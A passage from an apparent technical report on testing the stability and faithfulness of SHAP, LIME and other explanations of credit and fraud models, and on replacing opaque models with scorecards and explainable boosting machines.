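They varied the transactions but not the seed, so these values show whether the overall feature ranking holds across samples. They don't show whether one flagged payment would get the same reasons twice. The perfect score is also less useful than it looks, because a method that gave every customer the same four reasons would be perfectly stable too. For the graph model, SHAP ranked 64 internal numbers that mean nothing to an analyst, and removing the top five changed the estimated probability of fraud by only about 0.06.

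Uddin and Aziz also built a detector that weighted XGBoost and the LSTM according to how well their SHAP values agreed on each transaction. Its AUC was slightly higher than with fixed weights (0.884 against 0.877), but it was no better on the two measures that suit rare fraud. They say this is because the LSTM's attributions were unreliable.

Other measures use the attribution values themselves or focus on the top of the feature ranking. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) uses both the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a feature's importance divided by its average) and sequential rank agreement, which measures how much the rankings vary at each depth of the list.

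Changing the customer base can change the explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) applied SHAP to a real credit risk database and found that each customer's explanation depended on the portfolio used for comparison, and that the interventional and standard versions of TreeSHAP gave very similar results, even with correlated features. This suggests that the difference between the versions in the earlier two-tree example may often be small in practice, but the choice of reference case still matters.

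### Stability when defaults are rare

Most borrowers repay, so a credit model learns about default from a small share of its records. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, tested how this imbalance affects explanations. Using UK residential mortgage data from 2016 to 2020, they created datasets in which defaults were progressively rarer. LIME and SHAP explanations both became less stable as the imbalance grew, and two public credit datasets gave similar results.

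A likely reason for the instability is the small number of defaults. A set of 10,000 loans with a 1% default rate gives the model only 100 defaults to learn from, so a few unusual borrowers can change which features it relies on. If this is the cause, some of the instability is in the model, and a faithful explanation would have to reflect it.

Unstable explanations can be a bigger problem for models that weight each mistake by the money at stake. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) tested such models on four public datasets. The models reduced costs, but their explanations were significantly less stable than those of traditional models, particularly when defaults were rare. Banks should therefore test stability at their actual default rate. A test on data with equal numbers of good and bad loans, which developers often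 create for training, will probably overstate stability. Money laundering is rarer still, so the same caution applies when testing explanations of alerts.

### Change the case slightly

A validator can also make a change too small to matter, such as raising an applicant's income by 1%, and compare the explanations before and after. Ralinirina and colleagues added small random changes to 30 cases and scored the similarity of the attributions from 0 to 1. For XGBoost, SHAP scored 0.98 and LIME 0.66. For a neural network, where SHAP, like LIME, relies on random sampling, SHAP scored 0.69 and LIME 0.74. In some cases, TreeSHAP had given every XGBoost feature an attribution of zero, so the researchers had to adjust the calculation to get a score.

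A faithful explanation sometimes has to change between two similar applicants. In the three-tree example, one tree adds 0.6 to the score if debts exceed 40% of income and the applicant has been in their job for under three years. Debts may therefore be a leading reason for someone at 40.1% and a minor one for someone at 39.9%, in which case giving both the same explanation would be unfaithful.

The validator should therefore record the change in the score as well. If the reasons change but the score does not, the validator should investigate the explanation. If both change sharply, the model itself may be too sensitive to trivial differences.

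### Plant a known rule

With synthetic data, a validator can decide in advance which features matter. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a Bank of Spain paper that appeared in a journal in 2025, did this in five steps:

1. They generated 250 datasets resembling credit files, with 45 to 100 features and default rates between 3% and 7%.
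2. They set each feature's importance through how far its values overlapped between defaulters and other borrowers, and how much noise, missing data and extreme values it contained.
3. They trained an XGBoost model and a neural network to predict default on each dataset.
4. They ranked the features with SHAP and with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values between borrowers and measures how much worse the model predicts.
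5. They compared each ranking with the planted one.

For step 5, they used rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \rho^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}.$$

The fraction is the share of the top $d$ features that rankings $A$ and $B$ have in common, and $\rho$ controls how quickly the weight declines. At $\rho = 0.925$, one of the settings used, the top ten features carry about 75% of the weight.

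SHAP recovered the planted rankings better than permutation importance, particularly for XGBoost, though accuracy varied considerably with the dataset and the model. This supports using SHAP to rank features overall, but the test features were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −10% and 10%, and both methods work best under those conditions. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that features in real credit files are much more correlated.

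They also planted the ranking of feature importance in the data, not in the model. XGBoost predicted default better than the neural network on all 250 datasets, with an average AUC of 0.881 against 0.831. If the network failed to learn the planted ranking, a faithful explanation of the network would not match that ranking either, and the test would wrongly count the mismatch as an error in SHAP.

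A validator can avoid this by writing the model by hand instead of training it. For example, a short program could refuse everyone who uses a certain email provider and ignore everything else. The validator runs it on real applicants, whose age is correlated with their email provider, and checks whether the explanation software names only the provider. If it names anything else, such as age, there is an error in the software or its settings. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the bank's real model is far more complicated than the handwritten rule.

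### When two methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but almost all thought the numerical values from different methods could not be compared directly.

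Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal:

| Place | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High debts (raised the risk) | Missed payment (raised the risk) |
| 2 | Missed payment (raised the risk) | High debts (raised the risk) |
| 3 | Time in job (raised the risk) | Time in job (lowered the risk) |
| 4 | Credit inquiries (raised the risk) | Card balance (raised the risk) |

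The lists share three of four features, so feature agreement is 0.75. Two of the shared features have the same sign, so sign agreement is 0.5. Only time in the job has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.25. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. A bank could truthfully report any of these figures, so it should choose the measure before running the comparison. For an adverse action notice, sign agreement on the top four features is a sensible minimum. Two further measures compare the order of any features the user selects.

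Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on a criminal justice dataset with seven features, and they disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. This fits the Stanford study, in which good tools agreed on fewer features when the models were complex.

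LIME and SHAP can sometimes disagree and both be right, because a LIME slope and a Shapley value measure different things. But two ways of estimating the same quantity can also differ. When Uddin and Aziz explained the LSTM with two SHAP algorithms, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.49.

To see how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry. When participants saw a disagreement and KernelSHAP was one of the two options, they chose it 67% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it came out, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had faced disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring something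 such as fidelity.

Choosing the explanation that matches intuition favours plausible reasons over faithful ones. It is better to write down the question first, such as "which facts account for the gap between this applicant and the approved ones?", and then test each method against the model on that question. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, since LIME and SHAP can both go wrong on the same made-up applicants, whose combinations of features could not occur.

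### What an attribution alone cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions have no reliable answer in the attributions, however carefully software computes them. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score of the reference cases.
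- If a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and some reference cases lie outside the small range in question.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour further away.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions, and reasonably large neural networks meet the last. Now suppose an auditor uses only the attribution to decide between two accounts of how the model behaves near the applicant, such as "more income lowers the risk" and "more income raises it". The theorem states that

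$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the auditor's guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so an auditor who uses the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A made-up example shows why. Two lenders use credit utilisation as their only feature, and their models' risk estimates change in straight lines between these points:

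| Utilisation | Lender A's estimate | Lender B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% (the applicant) | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 25% | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the reference cases are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, both models have an average risk of 16%. The applicant's utilisation therefore has an attribution of +4 points in both. Cutting utilisation to 40% would lower the risk to 15% at lender A but raise it to 25% at lender B. The attribution depends on the model's behaviour across the whole range, so it can't show how risk changes near the applicant's current utilisation.

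For an auditor, the theorem rules out two common inferences. A positive attribution for utilisation does not establish that lower utilisation would help, and a zero attribution for neighbourhood does not establish that the model ignores neighbourhood. The theorem shows only that these inferences are not guaranteed to hold for every model of that type, so they may still hold for a particular bank's model. Knowing more about the model can help. For example, if developers have constrained it so that risk never falls as missed payments rise, the auditor already knows the direction of that effect. The theorem does not strictly cover boosted trees, because their output changes in steps, but a large ensemble could follow both curves in the table closely.

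Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical performance. For a simple family of one-feature curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tables of real data, including credit approvals, and tested small changes to one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, while LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better. The best method depends on the question. In the Stanford study, where the question was which features contributed most to a refusal, SHAP beat LIME on complex models.

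Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and others (2022) that attributions which change smoothly from case to case can fail to show which way an applicant near the model's decision boundary should move. Demanding very stable explanations can therefore make them less useful to people who narrowly missed approval. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple models with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to whole groups can avoid this. This is another reason for banks to group related features, provided they choose the groups well.

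### Questions the model can answer directly

An auditor who can run the model does not have to infer its behaviour from attributions. Narrow questions have direct tests:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Would this applicant have been approved without the missed payment? | Remove it and run the model again |
| Does this applicant's risk ever fall as missed payments rise? | Run the model for every possible number of missed payments |
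| Does neighbourhood affect any of these 5,000 decisions? | Change only the neighbourhood in each file and count the changed decisions |
| Are the stated reasons enough to explain the refusal? | Replace those features with values from approved applicants and see whether the model approves |

The results hold only for the files and values tested, and the altered files must be realistic. But the tests don't require choosing an attribution method, and another auditor can repeat them.

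Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs such a test needs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. With $n$ random values, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

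If risk changes by at most half a point per point of utilisation, an auditor can detect a one-point effect within a range of 20 about 99% of the time using 20 runs. Tests that vary many features together need far more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for an example with ten features, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

Tree ensembles don't satisfy the limit on how fast the output can change, but an auditor who can read the model can still get an exact answer. The output stays constant between thresholds, so the auditor needs to test only one value from each interval. If the trees split on income at 30 different thresholds, 31 runs show every score the applicant could get by changing income alone. For a supplier's closed model, the auditor has to guess where the thresholds are and could miss a narrow interval.

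### When the explained party picks the method

The lender that has to justify a refusal usually chooses the explanation method, the reference case, the scale and the groups of features. These choices can change which reason comes first, as in the example of the applicant with a 70% risk. A lender could correctly calculate several explanations and send the one least likely to provoke a complaint.

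Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Bordt and others (2022), who argue that post-hoc explanations do not work when the parties' interests conflict. The explanations are ambiguous, can be deliberately manipulated to mislead, and cannot supply a single true reason for a decision. A developer looking for bugs in their own model has every incentive to find the most accurate explanation, but a lender facing a discrimination claim may prefer a harmless one.

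The conflict also affects the tests. A bank could report the removal results for a model like Uddin and Aziz's and omit the keep-only results. Suppliers that sell both a model and the software that explains it have the same incentive to report selectively.

A bank can limit this freedom by fixing the method, settings and pass marks before anyone sees an explanation, and by requiring written approval for later changes. Validators should choose the test cases themselves and not show them to the developers. If reasonable settings produce different main reasons for a decision, the bank could list both. Outsiders can check an explanation best if they can run the model, so a supervisor investigating a complaint should ask for that access, not just more charts.

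### What the audit file should record

Most guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed require a bank to document a model's theory, assumptions and limitations. The explanation method needs the same documentation because it also rests on assumptions. Recording the model version matters particularly for models that update as new data arrive, since an auditor might otherwise explain last year's refusal with this year's model.

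A record for the applicant with a 70% risk could look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and decision | Credit model, version 4.2; risk 70%, cutoff 35%; copy of the input data |
| Method | Shapley values with independent fill-in, in percentage points; name and version of the software |
| Reference case | The 90 approved applicants in the development sample; stored copy |
| Seed and sample size | None: the software used every combination of features and every reference applicant |
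| Result | Missed payment 27, high debts 26; both on the notice |
| Removal test | Without the debts, risk falls to 20%; without the missed payment, to 30% |
| Keep-only test | Debts alone give 30%; missed payment alone gives 20% |
| Other settings tried | Reference case with neither problem: debts 35, missed payment 25. Log-odds: debts first |
| Known limits | The order of the two reasons depends on the settings, and the removal test favours the debts; half of the 60-point rise over someone with neither problem comes from the combination, which the notice does not mention |
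| Responsibility | Who chose the method and when, who validated it, and any changes since |

For a method that uses random samples, the file also needs the seed, the number of samples and how often the stated reasons changed between runs. It should include failed tests and rejected settings, because an auditor who sees only the final choice cannot tell whether the bank picked the method because it was accurate or because the bank preferred the answer it gave.

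## Replacing the opaque model with one that can be read

The lender would not need much of that audit file if it could read the reasons for its decisions directly from the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) for using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start.

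### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin starts from the premise that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it is right 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a false explanation, and nobody knows which one. This premise is strongest against surrogates, because a narrower statement, such as "without the missed payment, the lender would have approved the loan", can be exactly true of an opaque model.

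Rudin also argues that an opaque model does harm even when the explanation of it is right. A loan officer who knows something that isn't in the data can't tell how far to adjust an opaque score. Complicated models also tend to need more inputs, which leads to more data-entry mistakes. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs over 130 inputs. If 1% of entries are wrong, nearly three-quarters of forms will contain at least one error.

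The last premise is that opaque models are seldom much more accurate on tables of meaningful features, such as credit files. In 2018, FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted just as well, but is not a neutral source, having been on a team that won a prize there with an interpretable model. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a limited set of data usually allows many different models with almost the same accuracy, and that a large, varied collection of models probably includes a simple one. That is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular lender will find one.

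Rudin proposes banning opaque models in some high-stakes uses where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. It would be easier to enforce, because a supervisor would not have to prove that an equally accurate alternative exists.

Critics mainly dispute the premise about accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models cannot adequately capture many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and others that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. In banking, a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid and misses more payments that fund crime. Those harms are real, but the medical analogy is weaker for loans. Patients benefit from a more accurate diagnosis, whereas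 a refused borrower gains nothing from the lender's average accuracy and has a legal right to accurate reasons. The weight of the objection depends on how much accuracy a bank would actually lose.

### Scorecards and additive models

A scorecard gives points for yes-or-no conditions and compares the total with a cutoff. In an example from Lumadjeng and colleagues, high credit utilisation adds 5 points, a short time in work adds 3 and a low age adds 1, and the lender flags anyone with 6 or more. An older applicant with high utilisation and a short time in work scores 8. Fixing the utilisation would lower the score to 3, and a longer time in work would lower it to 5, so either change would be enough to avoid the flag.

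It is harder to choose good conditions and points. Rudin warns that rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression tends to give inaccurate scorecards. Newer software searches for the whole-number points directly, by minimising

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the error is the share of wrong decisions, an extra condition has to reduce that share by at least one percentage point. The scorecards that did so badly in the tests by Lumadjeng and colleagues split each numerical feature at its median, so they don't show how well a carefully built scorecard can perform.

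A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

The last sum is optional and covers pairs of features that act together. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, learns these curves from boosted trees. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe the training:

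1. The software fits a small tree to the current errors using a single feature, such as debts, and adds a small fraction of the result to the score.
2. It does the same for the next feature, using the errors that remain.
3. After the last feature it starts again, for up to about ten thousand rounds.
4. It adds up all the trees for each feature to get one curve.

An ordinary boosted ensemble also adds up trees, but each tree can use several features, so the sum can't generally be split into one curve per feature.

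Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe an additive model for the FICO data, in which each feature's curve is a set of steps. One feature is an "external risk estimate", where higher values mean a safer borrower:

| External risk estimate | Points towards risk |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
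| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

Training constrains the points to rise or stay the same as the estimate falls past each threshold, so a better estimate can never count against an applicant.

Some hybrid models add a nonlinear part to a readable core. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes one called penalized logistic tree regression. Trees with one or two splits create yes-or-no features, and a logistic regression weighs these alongside the original inputs.

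### Tree ensembles with a fixed direction

Developers can impose the same kind of rule, called a monotonic constraint, on a boosted ensemble. When a tree splits applicants by whether they have missed a payment, the software rejects the split if it would give a lower risk to those who have. If the split gives −0.2 to one side and +0.4 to the other, the software also sets a boundary between them, say 0.1. Later splits can't push the lower side above the boundary or the higher side below it. If risk never falls with missed payments in any tree, it can't fall in their sum.

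A constrained ensemble is still opaque, although an auditor knows the direction of each constrained feature's effect, provided the other features stay the same.

### Reading a reason from an additive score

In an additive model without pairs, a feature's contribution relative to a reference case $r$ is

$$f_j(x_j) - f_j(r_j).$$

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls an EBM's explanations of single predictions exact. The lender doesn't have to sample anything or divide up an interaction, and the result equals the Shapley value for the same reference case.

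The lender still has to choose that reference case. Suppose an additive model used the points in the table above, and an applicant with an estimate of 66 also got 1.2 points for recent credit inquiries. Compared with someone who has an estimate of 85 and no inquiries, the external estimate is the main reason, contributing 2.1 points. If the reference case has an estimate of 73 instead, the external estimate contributes only 0.7 points and the inquiries become the main reason. The curves don't determine which reference to use, because adding a point to every value on a curve and subtracting it from $\beta_0$ leaves every score the same. EBM software normally centres each curve on the average of the training data, which makes the average borrower the default reference.

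Pairs bring back the problem of dividing an interaction. The earlier model of high debts ($D$) and missed payments ($M$) can be written in more than one way:

| Same model, written two ways | Debts | Missed payment | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 + 20D + 10M + 30DM$ | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| $10 + 50D + 10M - 30D(1-M)$ | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The two formulas give every applicant the same risk. But for someone with both problems, the first appears to attribute half of the 60 points to the combination, and the second attributes none to it. Software has to use one version by convention.

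Pair charts are also easy to misread. In one EBM that Schwartz and colleagues trained, high earners with small loans appeared riskier in the chart for income and loan size than low earners with large loans, which the researchers considered contrary to financial sense. But a pair term only corrects the two separate curves, and both ran in the expected direction, so the total effect may have been sensible. Leaving pairs out may be the simplest solution, since adding nine pairs improved performance by at most 0.4% in the researchers' tests.

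### How much accuracy is lost

Schwartz and colleagues trained three models on LendingClub loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans. The EBM had an AUC of 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. They didn't tune the models extensively, so a bank might get a higher AUC from XGBoost. All three scores are low, which suggests that these application data contain little more information about default for a complex model to use.

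Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a much larger gap on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where logistic regression scored 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. An older benchmark of 41 methods, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* takes as its baseline, found that ensembles gained three to five points of AUC (0.03 to 0.05). Logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models, though, because it fits a straight line to each feature. Alcarva did not test an additive model that fits curves, which might have closed part of the gap.

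The more accurate network was also less fair to a disadvantaged group. That group received favourable outcomes at 58% of the comparison group's rate, against 67% under logistic regression. Adjusting the training to reduce the disparity raised the figure to 84% and still gave an AUC of 0.765. The logistic regression was also unfair, even though it was readable and used no sensitive attributes.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much monotonic constraints reduce predictive performance on five public datasets, using three boosting packages. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so an increase means worse predictions. Both performance losses in the table are relative changes, averaged over the packages.

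| Dataset | Features constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

Constraints reduced performance very little, if at all, on the two largest datasets. On the Polish data, they probably forced the effects of some financial ratios into a direction that doesn't match the true relationship. The German result is uncertain because the test set had only 300 loans. The figures measure how much performance is lost by fixing the direction of inputs' effects, which is only a small part of making a model readable.

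Fraud data can show much larger gaps. Uddin and Aziz tested their models on 118,108 online transactions, of which 4,133 were fraudulent. Their precision and recall figures imply these approximate counts:

| Model | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,467 | 2,666 | 3,907 |
| XGBoost | 1,633 | 2,500 | 1,048 |
| Graph neural network | 2,166 | 1,967 | 902 |

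XGBoost caught only 11% more fraud than logistic regression, but it raised about a quarter as many false alarms. The graph network, which also used links between transactions, caught nearly 50% more. This comparison also leaves out additive models with curves. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to random forests and XGBoost. It selects the top features with an EBM and then trains the rival models on those features, which could favour the EBM.

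### When a small gap matters

The value of extra accuracy depends on the number of decisions. Suppose a lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. If an opaque model lets it make the same number of loans with a default rate of 4.8% instead of 5%, the lender gains $1.1 million on 100,000 loans. On 1,000 loans it gains $11,000, which may not cover the cost of validating the model.

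*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European bank's XGBoost model that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day. About 0.08% of these are fraudulent, or about 3,360 a day, and the model catches 83% of them. A readable model that caught 82% would miss about 34 more frauds a day, or about 12,000 a year.

AUC can also understate losses when the cases that matter are rare. On the Polish data, the constraints cut AUC by less than 3% but PR-AUC by 14% to 16%. PR-AUC is roughly the share of flagged cases that are true, averaged as the model flags more cases. An investigator with time for only the top few hundred alerts would notice that loss. The rise in the Brier score matters to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probability, even if the ranking of borrowers hardly changes.

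A small average loss of accuracy can mean large changes for some borrowers. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe a comparison of constrained and unconstrained XGBoost models on LendingClub data. Accuracy differed only in the second decimal place, but the constraints pulled scores towards the middle. Some low-risk borrowers, often younger people with higher incomes, were rated riskier, and some people who later defaulted were rated safer. A bank should therefore compare average accuracy and also count the decisions that change.

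### What remains hard to read

Correlated features remain a problem even in a perfectly readable model. Suppose a lender's file contains two identical debt ratios. An additive model could give 20 points to the first and none to the second, or 10 to each, and make the same predictions. If a missed payment is worth 15 points, a notice based on the first version would list debt as the top reason, while one based on the second would list the missed payment. Each notice accurately describes its own model, but which model the lender has depends on chance or a software setting. A lender using SHAP makes this kind of arbitrary choice after training, but here it happens during training.

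Removing near-duplicate features before training helps. Schwartz and colleagues dropped lower-ranked features that were highly correlated with others, and the EBM's AUC rose from 0.6720 to 0.6725. Near-duplicates are easier to remove than the weaker correlations found in most credit files.

Size is another obstacle. Rudin cites an estimate that people can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two. The LendingClub model had 87 features, which allow 3,741 pairs. A customer needs only the few largest contributions, but a validator who wants to understand the whole model has to study every curve. But Schwartz and colleagues found no substantial improvement from adding features beyond the ten most important.

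Even a small decision tree can mislead its reader. Suppose a tree tests time in the job first and debts second, and refuses everyone with high debts regardless of time in the job. For an applicant with a short time in the job and high debts, the path to refusal includes both conditions, although the debts alone were enough. *No silver bullet* shows that reasons found by inspection can contain many such redundant conditions, and recommends removing them with software, which is fast for trees and rule lists. A lender with a readable model may therefore still need explanation software, though that software can give a provably correct answer.

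Finally, a readable formula may use inputs that are hard to interpret. One of the datasets that Lumadjeng and colleagues used describes card payments by principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original variables. Their pruned equation needed only three features, but an analyst could not tell a customer what any of them meant. A monitoring rule based on an account's anomaly score has the same problem. Even the prize-winning approach to the FICO data relies on an "external risk estimate", a score calculated elsewhere, so a refused applicant can learn that this estimate was low but not why.

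### Keeping an opaque model as a benchmark

Rudin accepts using opaque models to find out how accurate a model can be. Schwartz and colleagues do this by training XGBoost on every feature. They then rank the features with SHAP, train an EBM on the top few, compare the two models and refine the selection. SHAP's faults do less damage here because a misleading ranking leads to a worse choice of features, which shows up as lower accuracy rather than as a false reason given to an applicant.

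The bank can also study the cases where the two models disagree. If the benchmark correctly predicts defaults that the readable model misses among people with high debts and little time in their jobs, the developers can add that combination to the readable model and test it again. Rudin found something similar when predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data, but understanding the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved predictions significantly. SR 26-2 also suggests comparing a model with others, and the benchmark can serve that purpose.

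The benchmark must not influence lending decisions, however. If loan officers consult it on borderline applications, the readable model no longer fully explains a refusal.

In money-laundering monitoring, a bank could run the opaque model in the background and fully investigate a random sample of the accounts that only it flags. The number of genuine cases in the sample would show how much the readable model misses. If it misses a lot, the bank has a good argument for letting the opaque model raise alerts too, because banks don't have to give customers reasons for an alert. For consumer loans, where the bank does have to give reasons and the measured gaps in performance between the two kinds of model are often small, the readable model is the better default.
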